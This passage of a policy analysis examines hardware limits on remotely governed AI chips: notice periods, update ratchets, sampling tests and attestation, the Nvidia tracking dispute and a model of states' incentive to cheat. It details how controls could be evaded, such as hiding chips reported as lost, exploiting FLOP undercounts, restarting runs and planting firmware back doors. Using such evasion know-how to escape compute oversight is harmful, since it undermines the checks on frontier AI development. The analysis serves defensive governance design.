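| Same rules for every device | The rules can't read the chip's identity number or location | A rule about a type of chip that mainly one state uses |
| No new reporting | The rules can't send messages | Approvers who demand reports by other means |
| A minimum lifetime | The permanent code compares two dates | A long-lasting rule that forbids nearly everything |

The permanent code enforces the first two conditions by giving the rules no access to the identity number and no way to communicate. The chip therefore doesn't have to analyse the rules, which would be impossible in general. The permanent code must also handle any task that needs identities, such as forming a cluster from a list of chips. It can give the rules the number of chips in the cluster, but not their identities.

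A ban on reporting is easy to get around if the chip also needs an operating licence. Petrie and Aarne suggest enforcing guarantees without new hardware by giving owners new licences only after auditors have evidence that they followed the rules. This scheme would also let approvers demand any report they liked while the chip itself sent nothing. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues said that the design would never send information out without the owner's permission and review. However, the owner's permission means little if refusing it stops the chip.

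No condition of this kind can cover the purpose of an update, or whether a safety test measures what its designers claim.

### Notice before an update takes effect

A delay can help when the chip can't evaluate an update's content, because it gives people time to review it. Under a notice period, the approvers publish an update and every chip waits a set time, such as 30 days, before enforcing it.

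The chip needs evidence of when the approvers published the update, since they could write a false date in the file. The simplest method is to start the 30 days when the owner loads the file. Owners then always get the full 30 days, but they can delay the change by loading the file late. If the current policy lasts 90 days and owners can load its replacement on the last day, the old rules could remain in force for 120 days. A developer would then need only about 9,600 chips, instead of 13,000, to complete one more run of 10^26 FLOP under the old rules.

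The chip could instead look for the update in a dated public record. Petrie and Aarne suggest, for a different purpose, that a chip could confirm that data has existed for some time by finding its hash in the history of a public blockchain. The same check could confirm that an update had existed for 30 days. Nobody could read the update from its hash alone, so the approvers would also have to publish the complete file.

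### Exit windows on blockchains

Designers of blockchain software already use notice periods, with large sums of money at risk. A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain such as Ethereum. Developers who want to be able to change one usually put a proxy in front of it. The proxy is another contract, with a permanent address, that forwards requests to the first. Whoever controls the proxy can redirect it to new code.

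Many of these upgradeable contracts belong to rollups, cheaper networks built on top of Ethereum. Users deposit money in a rollup's contracts on Ethereum, so anyone who can change the contracts may be able to take the money. An exit window is the time users have to withdraw after an upgrade is announced and before it takes effect.

Ishmaev, Anceaume and colleagues (2025) examined 129 rollup projects in *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* and found that about 86% allowed instant upgrades without an exit window. In about half, operators could freeze withdrawals.

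Operators have a reason to keep this power. *Towards a Formal Foundation for Blockchain Rollups* (2024) describes a major theft from a service on Blast, a rollup that held more than $3 billion. Blast's operators quickly upgraded the system to block the attacker's transactions. A 30-day notice period would have made that upgrade too late. They could also have used the same power to block any other user. The paper also discusses dYdX, a rollup where any three of five keyholders could order an immediate code change, the same arrangement as the three-of-five quorum for chips.

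L2BEAT, a website that monitors rollups, grades them by how much power their operators have. L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* (2025) places projects under the full control of a few entities at Stage 0 and projects under the full control of code at Stage 2. The detailed specification, also called *The Stages Framework*, sets these conditions for upgrades:

| Stage | Notice before ordinary upgrades | Who can act at once |
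|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 days | A security council of at least eight members, 75% of whom must agree |
| 2 | 30 days | The council, but only for bugs that the blockchain itself can detect |

For example, if the system accepts two valid proofs that contradict each other, the contract can detect the fault without relying on the council. A governed chip could have a similar emergency rule. If it counted FLOP with two independently written programs, the approvers could skip the notice period by attaching a workload for which the programs gave different totals, because the chip could run both and confirm the fault. The rule wouldn't cover a mistake that both programs shared.

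### Two governance takeovers

Attackers have also exploited the notice process. Beanstalk was a lending platform whose users voted on changes with tokens. Its emergency procedure allowed a change after 24 hours if it had about two-thirds of the votes. On 17 April 2022, an attacker got enough votes by using a flash loan, which the borrower takes out and repays within a single transaction. They then passed a proposal that transferred $182 million out of the platform.

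The 24-hour wait gave users no useful warning. According to *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025), the proposal referred to an address where the attacker hadn't yet placed any code, so nobody could review the code. The attacker added it, voted and took the money in one transaction. *The Vulnerable Nature of Decentralized Governance in DeFi* (2023) adds that the attacker presented the proposal as a donation to Ukraine.

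An attacker took over Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency payments, by changing a proposal after voters had approved it. According to *SoK* (2024), the proposal, submitted in May 2023, closely resembled an earlier, accepted one. After the vote, the attacker destroyed its code and put malicious code in its place.

Signed updates prevent the simplest version of this swap, because any change to the file would invalidate the signatures. But an update could instruct the chip to fetch a safety test or a table of settings later, and the signatures would then cover only that instruction. A chip with a notice period should therefore reject any update that depends on files missing from the published version. The Beanstalk case also shows the risk of emergency procedures, since attackers will choose whichever route has the shortest wait.

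### Why chip owners need more than notice

A waiting period helps only if someone can act during it. L2BEAT's *Stages update* describes a possible attack on the rollup Optimism. The Optimism foundation could switch the system to a mode that accepted the foundation's own claims about users' balances, and 10 of the 13 council members could reverse a false claim within seven days. The foundation could bribe four members to do nothing, leaving only nine to vote for a reversal, then wait a week and take the users' money. A notice period for chips would be just as weak if only the approvers could cancel an update during it.

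Rollup users can also protect themselves by leaving, because the contracts on Ethereum can enforce a withdrawal even if the rollup's operator objects. Chip owners can't move their chips to another set of rules, and opening the enclosure may destroy the chips. They could sell them, but the buyers would be subject to the same update and so would offer less. An owner could use 30 days' notice to finish a job, go to court or move urgent work to other hardware, but probably not to replace a data centre.

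The notice period should therefore depend on what owners need to do. L2BEAT reasons similarly about the challenge period, the time in which anyone can dispute a false claim about a rollup's balances. Its *Stage 1 update* reduced the Stage 1 minimum from seven days to five, allowing one day to overcome economic attacks and four for network delays. Stage 2 still requires seven. For chips, the longest task might be moving a hospital's software to ordinary computers, which could take months.

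The closest equivalent to a blockchain user's right to withdraw is a chip owner's right to revert to a baseline ruleset, and it needs the same protection. IPTF, an Ethereum task force on privacy, warns that an operator who can upgrade a contract instantly can also remove its escape hatch. *Towards a Formal Foundation for Blockchain Rollups* says that an upgrade should take effect only after users have had time to complete a forced withdrawal, and that a delay alone isn't enough. On a chip, the baseline would have to be stored in permanent memory, and owners would need to be able to switch to it before the new rules took effect.

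Long notice periods make it harder to respond to real emergencies. One compromise lets the approvers impose a restriction immediately, but it ends after 14 days and they can't impose another without notice for 180 days. The permanent code would enforce both limits. A hostile quorum could then stop large-scale work for about 8% of the time, and any longer restriction would need full notice.

Designers also have to decide when to make the limits permanent. L2BEAT stresses that its stages measure only how much control people have, so a project can reach Stage 2 with very unsafe code. Handing control to code improves security only once the people in charge pose a greater risk than bugs do. New chips will have the most bugs, which is a reason to keep the limits correctable at first. But approvers may not want to give up their power later, so the chip could be built to lock its limits automatically,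 for instance by blowing a fuse two years after manufacture. The approvers would know the date, though, and a quorum could remove a limit before then.

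## How owners and rival states could check the limits

A permanent limit is useful only to people who can confirm that the chip contains it. Suppose a factory leaves the 30-day minimum policy lifetime out of a batch of chips. The chips work normally for years, and their owners discover the omission only when the approvers sign a policy that lasts one day. An owner who suspected the problem earlier couldn't test for it, because the test requires a signed update that breaks the limit, and only the approvers can sign one.

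The approvers could help by signing test updates, each harmless except that it breaks one limit. A working chip would reject them all. But passing these tests wouldn't rule out a back door, a hidden way around the limits. For example, the chip might skip the limits for any update that contains a secret 32-byte code, which nobody would find by trial and error.

An owner needs to check the chips in their own building, while a state that relies on a cap of 10^26 FLOP needs to check the chips in a rival's buildings, which it may have no right to enter.

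### Reading the code and the design

An owner can check the rules and limits in updatable firmware by compiling the open-source code and comparing the result with the file on the chip. The strongest limits are in read-only memory and the circuits around it, so the chip's design must also be public for owners to check them. *Unleashing OpenTitan's Potential* (2024) describes OpenTitan as the first open-source design for a silicon root of trust, the security chip whose checks the rest of a device relies on.

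A separate guarantee processor is easier to open to inspection than a whole AI chip. Petrie and Aarne point out that it can be smaller and simpler, and that its designers could publish the design without revealing trade secrets. Using the small processors already inside Nvidia's GPUs would be quicker, but their designs are generally proprietary, and auditors would find it harder to confirm what those processors do.

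Publishing a design doesn't reveal every weakness in it. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival states design the components together and justify each choice in detail, so that a choice with no good technical reason would look suspicious. They think this matters most for the enclosure. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a short program is correct, but they have no comparable method for a physical barrier.

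The checks could also run on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers configure after manufacture. Petrie and Aarne note that auditors could inspect the published configuration, and that the chip's uniform structure might make physical alterations easier to spot. Engineers could arrange the same logic differently on different devices, so a saboteur in the factory wouldn't know which part to alter. But anyone who can load a new configuration can delete a limit, so the FPGA would need a permanent lock on the part that enforces the limits.

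### Testing a sample of finished chips

A factory could still build devices that differ from the published design. Aarne and Petrie propose extensive tests on a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. Testers would feed the devices unusual inputs, check that tampering disables them, and compare detailed images of the circuits with the design.

If testers sample a share p of all devices and an attacker has altered n devices, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered device is 1 − (1 − p)^n. (Aarne and Petrie's footnote mislabels this formula as the chance that the sample includes none, but they use it correctly and find a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 altered devices.) They add that testers might save money by doing the most expensive imaging on only part of the sample. The last column assumes that only one sampled device in ten gets the examination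 that would reveal the alteration.

| Altered devices | Chance of detection if testers fully examine the whole sample | Chance if they fully examine a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 3,200 | 96% | 27% |
| 13,000 | Over 99.9% | 73% |

The last two rows show how many chips could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in a year and in 90 days. Sampling is therefore a good defence against attempts to free enough chips for a large training run, if testers examine the whole sample closely. It offers little protection against an attacker who needs only one altered device, for instance to copy a powerful model out of governed hardware.

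Sampling works best when a limit is missing from every chip, because the first one tested will reveal the problem. Code in read-only memory should be identical throughout a production run. The approvers' public keys are harder to check this way, because the factory loads them into each chip separately and could add an extra key to a few.

Aarne and Petrie want someone other than the manufacturer to test every guarantee processor. They also want customers to receive randomly chosen devices, so that a manufacturer that had altered 1,000 chips couldn't direct them to a particular rival. They suggest giving sample devices to independent security researchers as well.

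### Duplicate processors

If two rival blocs each supply a guarantee processor for the same device, each bloc needs to trust only its own processor. Aarne and Petrie add that other countries could trust the device as long as they believed the two blocs weren't colluding.

This arrangement protects people who rely on restrictions much better than those who rely on permissions. One dishonest processor can't loosen the rules, but it can refuse work that the baseline ruleset permits, and that lockdown takes away the owner's protection. A two-thirds vote among three processors would help only if at least two are honest.

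Both blocs also have to trust the enclosure around the part that compares the processors' outputs. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. They guess that the duplication might raise the cost of the security measures from about 5% to 10% of the AI chip's cost.

Alternatively, each bloc could build the enclosures for the other's chips, since it would want them to be as hard to open as possible. Aarne and Petrie don't think this would work for guarantee processors, because bloc A could hide a flaw in the licensing mechanism and later use it to restrict bloc B's chips.

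### Attestation and missing chips

Attestation extends some of these checks to chips in other people's buildings. If a chip signs a statement that it is running version 8, a rival state can read the published code for version 8 and see which limits it contains. The statement doesn't show that the chip's circuits match their design. If the limits are in ordinary firmware, it also doesn't show that version 9 will keep them.

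The rival also has to trust whoever vouches for the chip's key. According to ServerNews' *NVIDIA представила платформу Fleet Intelligence для мониторинга парка ИИ-ускорителей*, Nvidia's monitoring service checks a GPU's firmware using the company's own root certificates, remote checking service and reference lists. A customer can use this to confirm that the firmware is the version Nvidia approved, but it gives very little assurance to a government that suspects Nvidia itself.

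Attestation can't distinguish a chip lost at sea from one that a government has moved to a secret data centre, because neither responds. Suppose a state with a million governed chips reports 3,200 missing, enough for a year-long run at the cap. That is 0.32% of its stock, so the report won't look suspicious if states commonly lose about that share.

Aarne and Petrie observe that this excuse works only if some chips really do go missing, so reducing genuine losses would make false reports much harder to believe. They suggest the following measures:

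- An international registry would record who owns each device, and inspectors would visit random sites to confirm that the devices are still there.
- Owners would send broken devices to a trusted facility that destroys them.
- Each device would log when it was switched on and off, and its owner would have to explain any gaps.
- Tamper-resistant cameras would watch installed clusters without revealing what they compute.

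Missing chips are a smaller problem if they enforce rules on their own. A smuggled chip with an intact guarantee processor still blocks runs above its cap, and its policy still expires. But the state that hid it can attack the enclosure in private for as long as it likes, and tamper-evident seals don't help if no inspector sees them.

Expiry also fails to stop missing chips if one renewal file works on every chip in the world, because the state can load that file onto the chips it claims to have lost. Cutting off those chips would require a separate licence for each device, which would bring back the power to shut down individual owners' chips.

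### The dispute over Nvidia's chips

Governments and chip buyers already argue about remote control of AI chips. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20, an AI chip Nvidia sold there. According to the statement quoted by TRT World (2025), the regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips had mature technology for tracking, location and remote shutdown. It also mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported that the regulator asked Nvidia for explanations and proof (*China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks*, 2025).

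Nvidia denied the claim, telling the Associated Press in a statement carried by Fortune (2025) that its chips have no back doors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them". It later wrote in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors".

The post also argued against adding such controls. According to PC Perspective's *NVIDIA Says No To Backdoors In Their Hardware* (2025), it said that users can't turn off a control built into hardware, as they can with optional software such as a service that finds a lost phone, and that nobody can patch a flaw in it. The post gave the example of the Clipper Chip, an American encryption chip of the 1990s with built-in government access.

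Outsiders have little way to test China's allegation or Nvidia's denial, because much of the relevant design is proprietary. China is also trying to reduce its dependence on foreign chips, so its complaint may reflect industrial policy as well as fear. Even if the denial is true, it covers only the chips as they are today. Nvidia signs its own firmware and could later sign a version that does more.

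### From optional software to a condition of sale

Nvidia's monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, dates from December 2025. Customers install a program on their servers that sends data about their GPUs to Nvidia's cloud service. Nvidia (2026) published the program's source code so that customers can audit it. Jacobs reported in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the tool could show a GPU's location but could not disable the GPU or change its behaviour. Because use was optional, Jacobs thought the tool was unlikely to do much against smuggling.

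The tool became less optional during 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which cites Bloomberg, cloud providers in the region had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, a status that brings preferred access to chips. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require some cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in AI computing to use the tool. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool would verify the chips' identity and location for audits by the US Commerce Department. The tool already covered more than 100,000 GPUs, and Nvidia also planned to check customers' sites after delivery.

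TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia hadn't disclosed how it would enforce the requirement or penalise customers who ignored it. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that the announcement gave no start date.

A tool that customers could decline in December 2025 became compulsory for some of them within a year. Nvidia imposed the requirement through its terms of business and didn't have to change any chip, so a limit on firmware updates wouldn't have prevented it.

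American lawmakers may soon require some form of chip tracking. The main proposal is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* relayed a press report that the original bill left room for further measures, including remote kill switches. The version a House committee passed in March 2026 called for location verification, reports of suspected diversion and a study of further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

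The Act was close to passing in early December 2026. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. Negotiators hadn't yet released the final text. By Eastland's account, the Act would make the Commerce Department require a mechanism for location tracking or inventory monitoring on advanced AI chips sent abroad.

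| Measure | What it reports | Can it stop a chip? | Does it limit later updates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet Intelligence as an optional tool | Location, identity, firmware and performance | No | No |
| Nvidia's requirement of November 2026 | Location and identity, for audits | No, though Nvidia could refuse further sales | None reported |
| Chip Security Act, as reported in December 2026 | Location or inventory, and suspected diversion | Not by the reported requirement | None reported |

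Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that neither the Act nor location checks based on reply times require a kill switch. It also cites research suggesting that the firmware update to support such checks might cost less than a million dollars. A single later update could turn the tracking system into a region lock by making the chip stop when it receives no confirmation of its location.

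A limit could prevent this by keeping the location code separate from the code that decides whether the chip runs. Permanent code would have to enforce the separation, and foreign buyers would need some way to inspect it. The Chinese regulator's demand for proof suggests that a company's word isn't enough.

### A model of the incentive to cheat

States that depend on the limits also have to ask whether their rivals would gain by cheating. Aarne and Petrie's model of a race between two blocs gives a rough answer. Each bloc can keep an agreement to restrain AI development or secretly break it, and if the other finds out, both start racing. The model has four quantities:

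- The value of keeping the agreement is 1.
- U(W) is the value of winning the race, measured on the same scale.
- P(doom) is the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides.
- P(W|D) is the chance that the side that cheats first wins, if there is no catastrophe.

Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. The side that cheats first therefore expects a payoff of U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D), and cooperation is stable if this is less than 1.

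Aarne and Petrie set U(W) at 1.5 and P(doom) at 0.1. The first two factors then multiply to 1.35, so cooperation is stable if P(W|D) is below 1/1.35, or about 0.74. A state would gain from cheating only if it thought its chance of winning was above about 74%.

The result depends heavily on the inputs:

| Value of winning | Chance of catastrophe | Cooperation is stable if the first cheat's chance of winning is below |
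|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 0.70 |
| 1.5 | 10% | 0.74 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.56 |
| 2 | 33% | 0.75 |
| 3 | 10% | 0.37 |

With equal opponents and no head start, each side would win half the time. In the last row, a state gains by cheating even then. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that U(W) would be between 2 and 10 if states valued extra territory and resources in proportion to the amount gained. They chose 1.5 as a compromise between that range and the value for a state that cares little about gains beyond its present position. Their figure for catastrophe draws on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5%. They set their own figure higher because the survey didn't assume an uncontrolled race.

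One of their printed thresholds is wrong. They write that cooperation is stable for any P(W|D) if P(doom) is above 1/U(W). Setting P(W|D) to its maximum of 1 turns their formula into U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) < 1, so P(doom) must be above 1 − 1/U(W). The two thresholds agree only when U(W) is 2.

For a U(W) of 1.5, the printed threshold is 67% and the correct one is 33%, so the printed version makes agreements look less stable than the model implies. When U(W) is above 2, it makes them look more stable, which is the dangerous kind of error. If U(W) is 3 and P(doom) is 40%, nobody would cheat under the printed rule, but a state with a 60% chance of winning would gain by cheating, with an expected payoff of 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 1.08. The mistake doesn't affect the threshold of 0.74.

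Aarne and Petrie also concede that states would probably rather lose the race than face a catastrophe. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the threshold of 0.74 would fall to about 0.68, because a failed attempt to win would hurt the cheating state less.

### Why binding rules may be less stable

Better checking makes cooperation more stable by reducing P(W|D). If a state discovers a violation within days, the violator has had little time to build a lead. Under an agreement based only on verification, the other side can also stop limiting itself at once, which Aarne and Petrie think keeps P(W|D) close to one half.

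Under binding rules, the other side would first have to free its own chips, which might take months. A firmware flaw could be especially dangerous because it might let the cheating state free a great many chips at once.

Suppose the first to cheat would win 55% of the time under verification and 80% of the time under binding rules. With the original values of 1.5 and 0.1, cheating is worth 0.74 under verification and 1.08 under binding rules, so only the agreement based on verification is stable. These percentages are invented, and binding rules should make successful cheating rarer. But a low chance of success doesn't remove the incentive. If a state can look for a flaw in secret and loses little by finding nothing, it has reason to keep looking. Inspectors and intelligence agencies therefore have to detect failed attempts as well as successful ones.

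When an agreement that relies on verification collapses, both sides still have large numbers of unrestricted chips and can immediately turn them to dangerous work. This could raise P(doom), which in the model makes cheating less attractive but any collapse worse. Aarne and Petrie also describe a case that favours binding rules, in which a state could win or cause a catastrophe within hours of breaking the agreement, too soon for even a quick response to help. They didn't find this very plausible in 2025.

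Permanent limits could do more harm if one state escapes them. If an update needs four of five signatures, four honest states that discover the fifth has escaped a cap can sign a higher cap for themselves. Under a tighten-only ratchet they can't, even if all of them agree, so the ratchet that best protects them against a rival's change of mind also leaves them least able to respond if that rival cheats. A state worried about this might prefer a voluntary cap that each side renews every year, or a separate rule that suspends the ratchet when several states prove that chips are violating it. Designers would then have to decide what proof a chip could check without trusting the states that supplied it.

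## One set of limits followed through six events

A real chip would combine several limits, and each one changes the effect of the others. The invented configuration below shows this. It resembles the basic configuration that Aarne and Petrie consider simple and likely workable, but uses three approvers and a baseline ruleset instead of full lockdown.

The approvers are three blocs, A, B and C. Every governed chip has the following rules in permanent code:

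- **New rules.** All three blocs must sign a new policy, including one that changes the list of approvers.
- **Lifetime.** A policy ends 90 days after the blocs sign it, on the same date for every chip.
- **Extension.** Any two blocs can prolong a policy by 90 days. One extension file works on every chip.
- **Rollback protection.** Installing a policy raises the chip's counter, and the chip then refuses older versions.
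- **Baseline ruleset.** After its policy expires, a chip can still do any work in a cluster of up to 256 chips, with slow links to everything outside.

The limit of 256 chips is generous compared with some proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, covers any cluster with more than the capacity of 16 Nvidia H100s. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes two ways to restrict clusters, a predefined group of chips or an adjustable cap on how many chips can connect. The limit here has to be fixed, because if the blocs could adjust it, they could set it to one chip, and the baseline would protect almost nothing.

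On day 0, every chip runs version 7, which caps training runs at 10^26 FLOP and expires on day 90. Each chip sustains 10^15 FLOP per second.

### Event 1: the blocs agree to tighten the rules

On day 30, all three blocs sign version 8, which halves the cap to 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Chips that install it enforce the new cap at once and can't return to version 7. Owners who don't install it keep the old cap until day 90, when their chips fall back to the baseline. After that, any owner who wants to train large models has to install version 8.

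Owners who delay updating gain an advantage. In the 60 days between the signing and the expiry of version 7, a developer with about 19,300 chips could complete one more run at the old cap. Expiry ends this advantage, and rollback protection stops owners who have already updated from returning to the old cap.

A developer might also get around the lower cap by training a model up to 5 × 10^25 FLOP, saving it, and loading it into a "new" run as if it were ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that chips could refuse outside data until an auditor or a public record shows that it is several months old. By their estimate, a developer held to 10^26 FLOP would then need at least 30 months to reach 10^27 by restarting. Under version 8, a developer could get back to the old cap with only one restart, so if the waiting period were three months, the halved cap would delay them by roughly three months.

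### Event 2: one bloc refuses every renewal

Suppose instead that C signs neither version 8 nor any extension. On day 80, A and B extend version 7 to day 180, and they can do the same every 90 days for as long as they both want to. Nobody's chips stop, because the extension threshold lets A and B extend without C. That threshold is a rule about who signs, not a limit on what the signers can do.

C gains from refusing if it likes the cap of 10^26 FLOP, because it has blocked any reduction without giving anything up. If it refused because it wanted a stricter cap, it has achieved nothing.

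C has also taken a risk, because A and B could withhold the extension file, and C's chips would then fall back to the baseline on day 90. C's best hope would be a leaked copy of the file, because one copy would restore all of its chips.

If B joined C in refusing, no extension would be possible, and every chip in the world would be limited to small clusters from day 90.

### Event 3: researchers find a flaw in the enforcement code

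On day 20, researchers discover that version 7 counts only a tenth of the operations in a certain number format. A developer who uses that format can train with 10^27 FLOP before the chips block the run. Engineers write a correction, and all three blocs sign it as version 8 on day 30.

Honest owners install the correction within days. Others can exploit the flaw until version 7 expires on day 90, and because the code is public, they can learn how from the correction. A developer with about 38,600 chips could complete a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, twice the cap, between the signing and the expiry. With the one-month lifetime that Aarne and Petrie suggest for early firmware, version 7 would have expired by day 30.

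The correction needs C's signature, like any other new policy. If C withholds it, A and B have to choose between extending a version they know to be faulty and letting every chip fall back to the baseline. C could demand major concessions in return for its signature, especially if A and B have more large data centres to lose than C does.

### Event 4: all three blocs target a fourth state

State D has no signing key. It owns 100,000 governed chips of a type that few other countries use. On day 30, the three blocs sign a version 8 that slows this type to a tenth of its normal speed.

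No limit in the configuration blocks the rule. It has three valid signatures and a higher version number, and it applies equally to every chip of that type. D can ignore it until day 90, then has to choose between two bad options for each chip:

| D's choice after day 90 | Small clusters | A run of 10^26 FLOP on all 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Install version 8 | A tenth of normal speed | About 116 days, instead of 12 |
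| Fall back to the baseline | Normal speed | Impossible |

D would probably divide its chips. Hospitals and other services could use the baseline at full speed, while research centres could install version 8 and accept the slowdown. As long as the blocs keep the rule in force, they can train ten times as fast as D, at least on chips of this type.

The baseline is D's only lasting protection, and D would have the same baseline if the blocs had banned all work on its chips instead of slowing them. It limits how much the blocs can take from D, but even with it, a state that wants to do frontier research loses most of what it cares about.

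### Event 5: two blocs secretly extend the old rules

All three blocs sign the halved cap on day 30, as in the first event. A and B then secretly extend version 7 and load the extension onto 3,200 chips that they have reported as lost. If A and B keep signing extensions, these chips can finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a year, while C obeys a cap half that size.

None of the chip's limits stops this, because the hidden chips never install version 8. C's main defence is to ask for attestations, which the hidden chips won't provide. Attestation may also be unreliable for chips that a rival state can physically attack. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says there is a substantial but narrowing gap between today's commercial attestation and a version that could withstand such a state.

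The damage depends on how much version 8 changed. If it halved a cap, A and B gain a factor of two. If it corrected the flaw in the third event, their hidden chips can keep exploiting a tenfold undercount, though they would need many more chips to use all of it.

Both simple remedies would have helped C in the second event. If extensions had needed all three signatures, C alone could have sent every chip to the baseline on day 90. A one-year maximum on extensions would have ended the hidden use of version 7 by day 455, but it would also have sent every chip to the baseline on that date if C was still refusing to sign.

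If C discovered the hidden chips, it would wonder how many others existed. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a state caught cheating could help rebuild trust by temporarily accepting more intrusive inspections. That seems more likely to work if the state gained only a small lead by cheating.

### Event 6: one bloc loses its signing key

On day 40, a fire destroys the only copy of C's private key. The chips keep running version 7 until day 90, and A and B can then extend it. But no new policy can take effect without C's signature, including one that replaces C's key.

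The chips behave as they did in the second event, when C refused to sign, but a refusal can end in a compromise, while a lost key freezes the rules permanently. Either A or B can now end all large-scale work by refusing to extend, since no third bloc can take its place. C loses its influence over new rules and extensions. If researchers later find a flaw in version 7, the only remedy is to let it expire and accept the baseline.

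The International Association for Cryptologic Research made this mistake in its 2025 online election. Three trustees each held part of the key needed to decrypt the result. According to Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, the system needed all three parts so that no two trustees could collude. One trustee lost his part, and the association had to cancel the election. Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025) reports that the association then decided to switch to a system that needs only two of the three parts.

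The association could change its procedure without the lost key, but the three blocs couldn't, because lowering the threshold on the chips would itself require all three signatures. They would have needed to prepare for a lost key, for instance by putting spare public keys for every bloc on each chip at the factory.

### Adding a loosen-only ratchet

If the chips also had a loosen-only ratchet, every chip would reject the third event's correction to the FLOP count, because the correction tightens the rules.

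The ratchet would also accept a correction in the other direction. If version 7 had counted every operation twice, the repair would permit more work. Such corrections matter because enforcement hardware can also be too strict. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* warns that flaws in the security circuits it describes could block legitimate use.

The blocs could still get rid of the faulty version by letting it expire. What happens next depends on a detail that designers would have to settle, namely which rules the chip uses for comparison once it has fallen back to the baseline:

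- **The baseline.** The corrected version 8 permits far more than the baseline does, so the chip accepts it as a loosening. The flaw is gone by day 90, as it was without the ratchet. But the blocs can now tighten any rule by letting a policy expire and signing a stricter one, so the ratchet only delays them.
- **The last policy installed.** The chip remembers version 7 and still rejects the correction. The blocs have to extend the faulty version or leave every chip on the baseline permanently.

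In the fourth event, D's chips would refuse the slowdown at first. If the chips compared new rules with the baseline, the blocs could wait for version 7 to expire and then offer a slowdown that applied only to clusters of more than 256 chips. D could then run small clusters at full speed and large ones at a tenth of that speed. This is slightly better for D than before, because it would no longer have to choose between the two for each chip.

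If the chips compared new rules with version 7, the blocs could never impose the slowdown. They could still extend version 7 for themselves and withhold the extension file from D. All of D's chips would then fall back to the baseline on day 90, which would be worse for its researchers than a tenfold slowdown. However, the exclusion would fail if anyone leaked the file, and the blocs couldn't present it as a safety rule. D would therefore be better protected against a disguised attack, but an open one could harm it more.

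### Adding a 60-day notice period

If there were no ratchet and chips enforced new rules only 60 days after the blocs published them, the correction from day 30 would become compulsory on day 90, although owners could adopt it earlier. Owners who did not want the correction could have waited until day 90 anyway, so the notice period would make no difference.

A notice period would matter much more if the blocs signed the correction on day 80. Without one, owners could exploit the flaw for another 10 days, and a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP in that time would take about 231,000 chips. With one, they could have 60 days, and the same run would take about 38,600 chips.

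In general, if a policy has r days left when the blocs sign its replacement, an unwilling owner can keep the old rules for r days without a notice period. With one, the delay is the larger of r and 60, assuming the blocs keep the old policy valid in the meantime. If the blocs are equally likely to sign on any day of the 90, the average delay rises from 45 days to 65:

(2/3 × 60) + (1/3 × 75) = 65

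The first term covers policies with less than 60 days left. The second covers the rest, which have 75 days left on average.

If a new policy is signed less than 60 days before the old one is due to expire, there is a gap before the new one becomes compulsory. A correction signed on day 80 would leave a gap of 50 days. Two blocs could fill it by extending version 7, but the flaw would remain. Otherwise, owners would have to adopt the correction early or fall back to the baseline, so they wouldn't really have 60 days' notice.

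D faces the same difficulty in the fourth event. Without a notice period, the blocs could sign the slowdown on day 89 and leave D one day to prepare. With one, D would learn of the rule at least 60 days before it became compulsory. But the blocs could still let version 7 expire during those 60 days, because a notice period applies to new rules and not to a refusal to renew. To close this gap, the permanent code would also have to keep the old policy valid until the notice ran out. That still wouldn't help D if the blocs stopped renewing without publishing a new rule.

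The useful part of the notice would also be shorter than 60 days. L2BEAT's *The Risk Rosette Framework*, a set of ratings for blockchain networks, subtracts the time users need to exit from the warning they get before an upgrade. By that calculation, if D needed 45 days to move its essential services to ordinary computers, it would have 15 days to decide. L2BEAT gives its best rating only to networks that leave users at least 30 days.

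### What each limit removes

The table shows how each limit affects the five powers that make remote control unlimited. "Worsens" means the limit gives the approvers more of that power over owners.

| Limit | Singling out | Secrecy | Suddenness | Severity | No escape | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback protection | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Worsens | Nobody can undo a faulty update without new signatures |
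| Expiring policies | Leaves | Leaves | Reduces, until the end date | Leaves | Worsens | Approvers can stop work by signing nothing |
| Minimum lifetime | Leaves | Leaves | Reduces | Leaves | Leaves | Flaws stay open longer |
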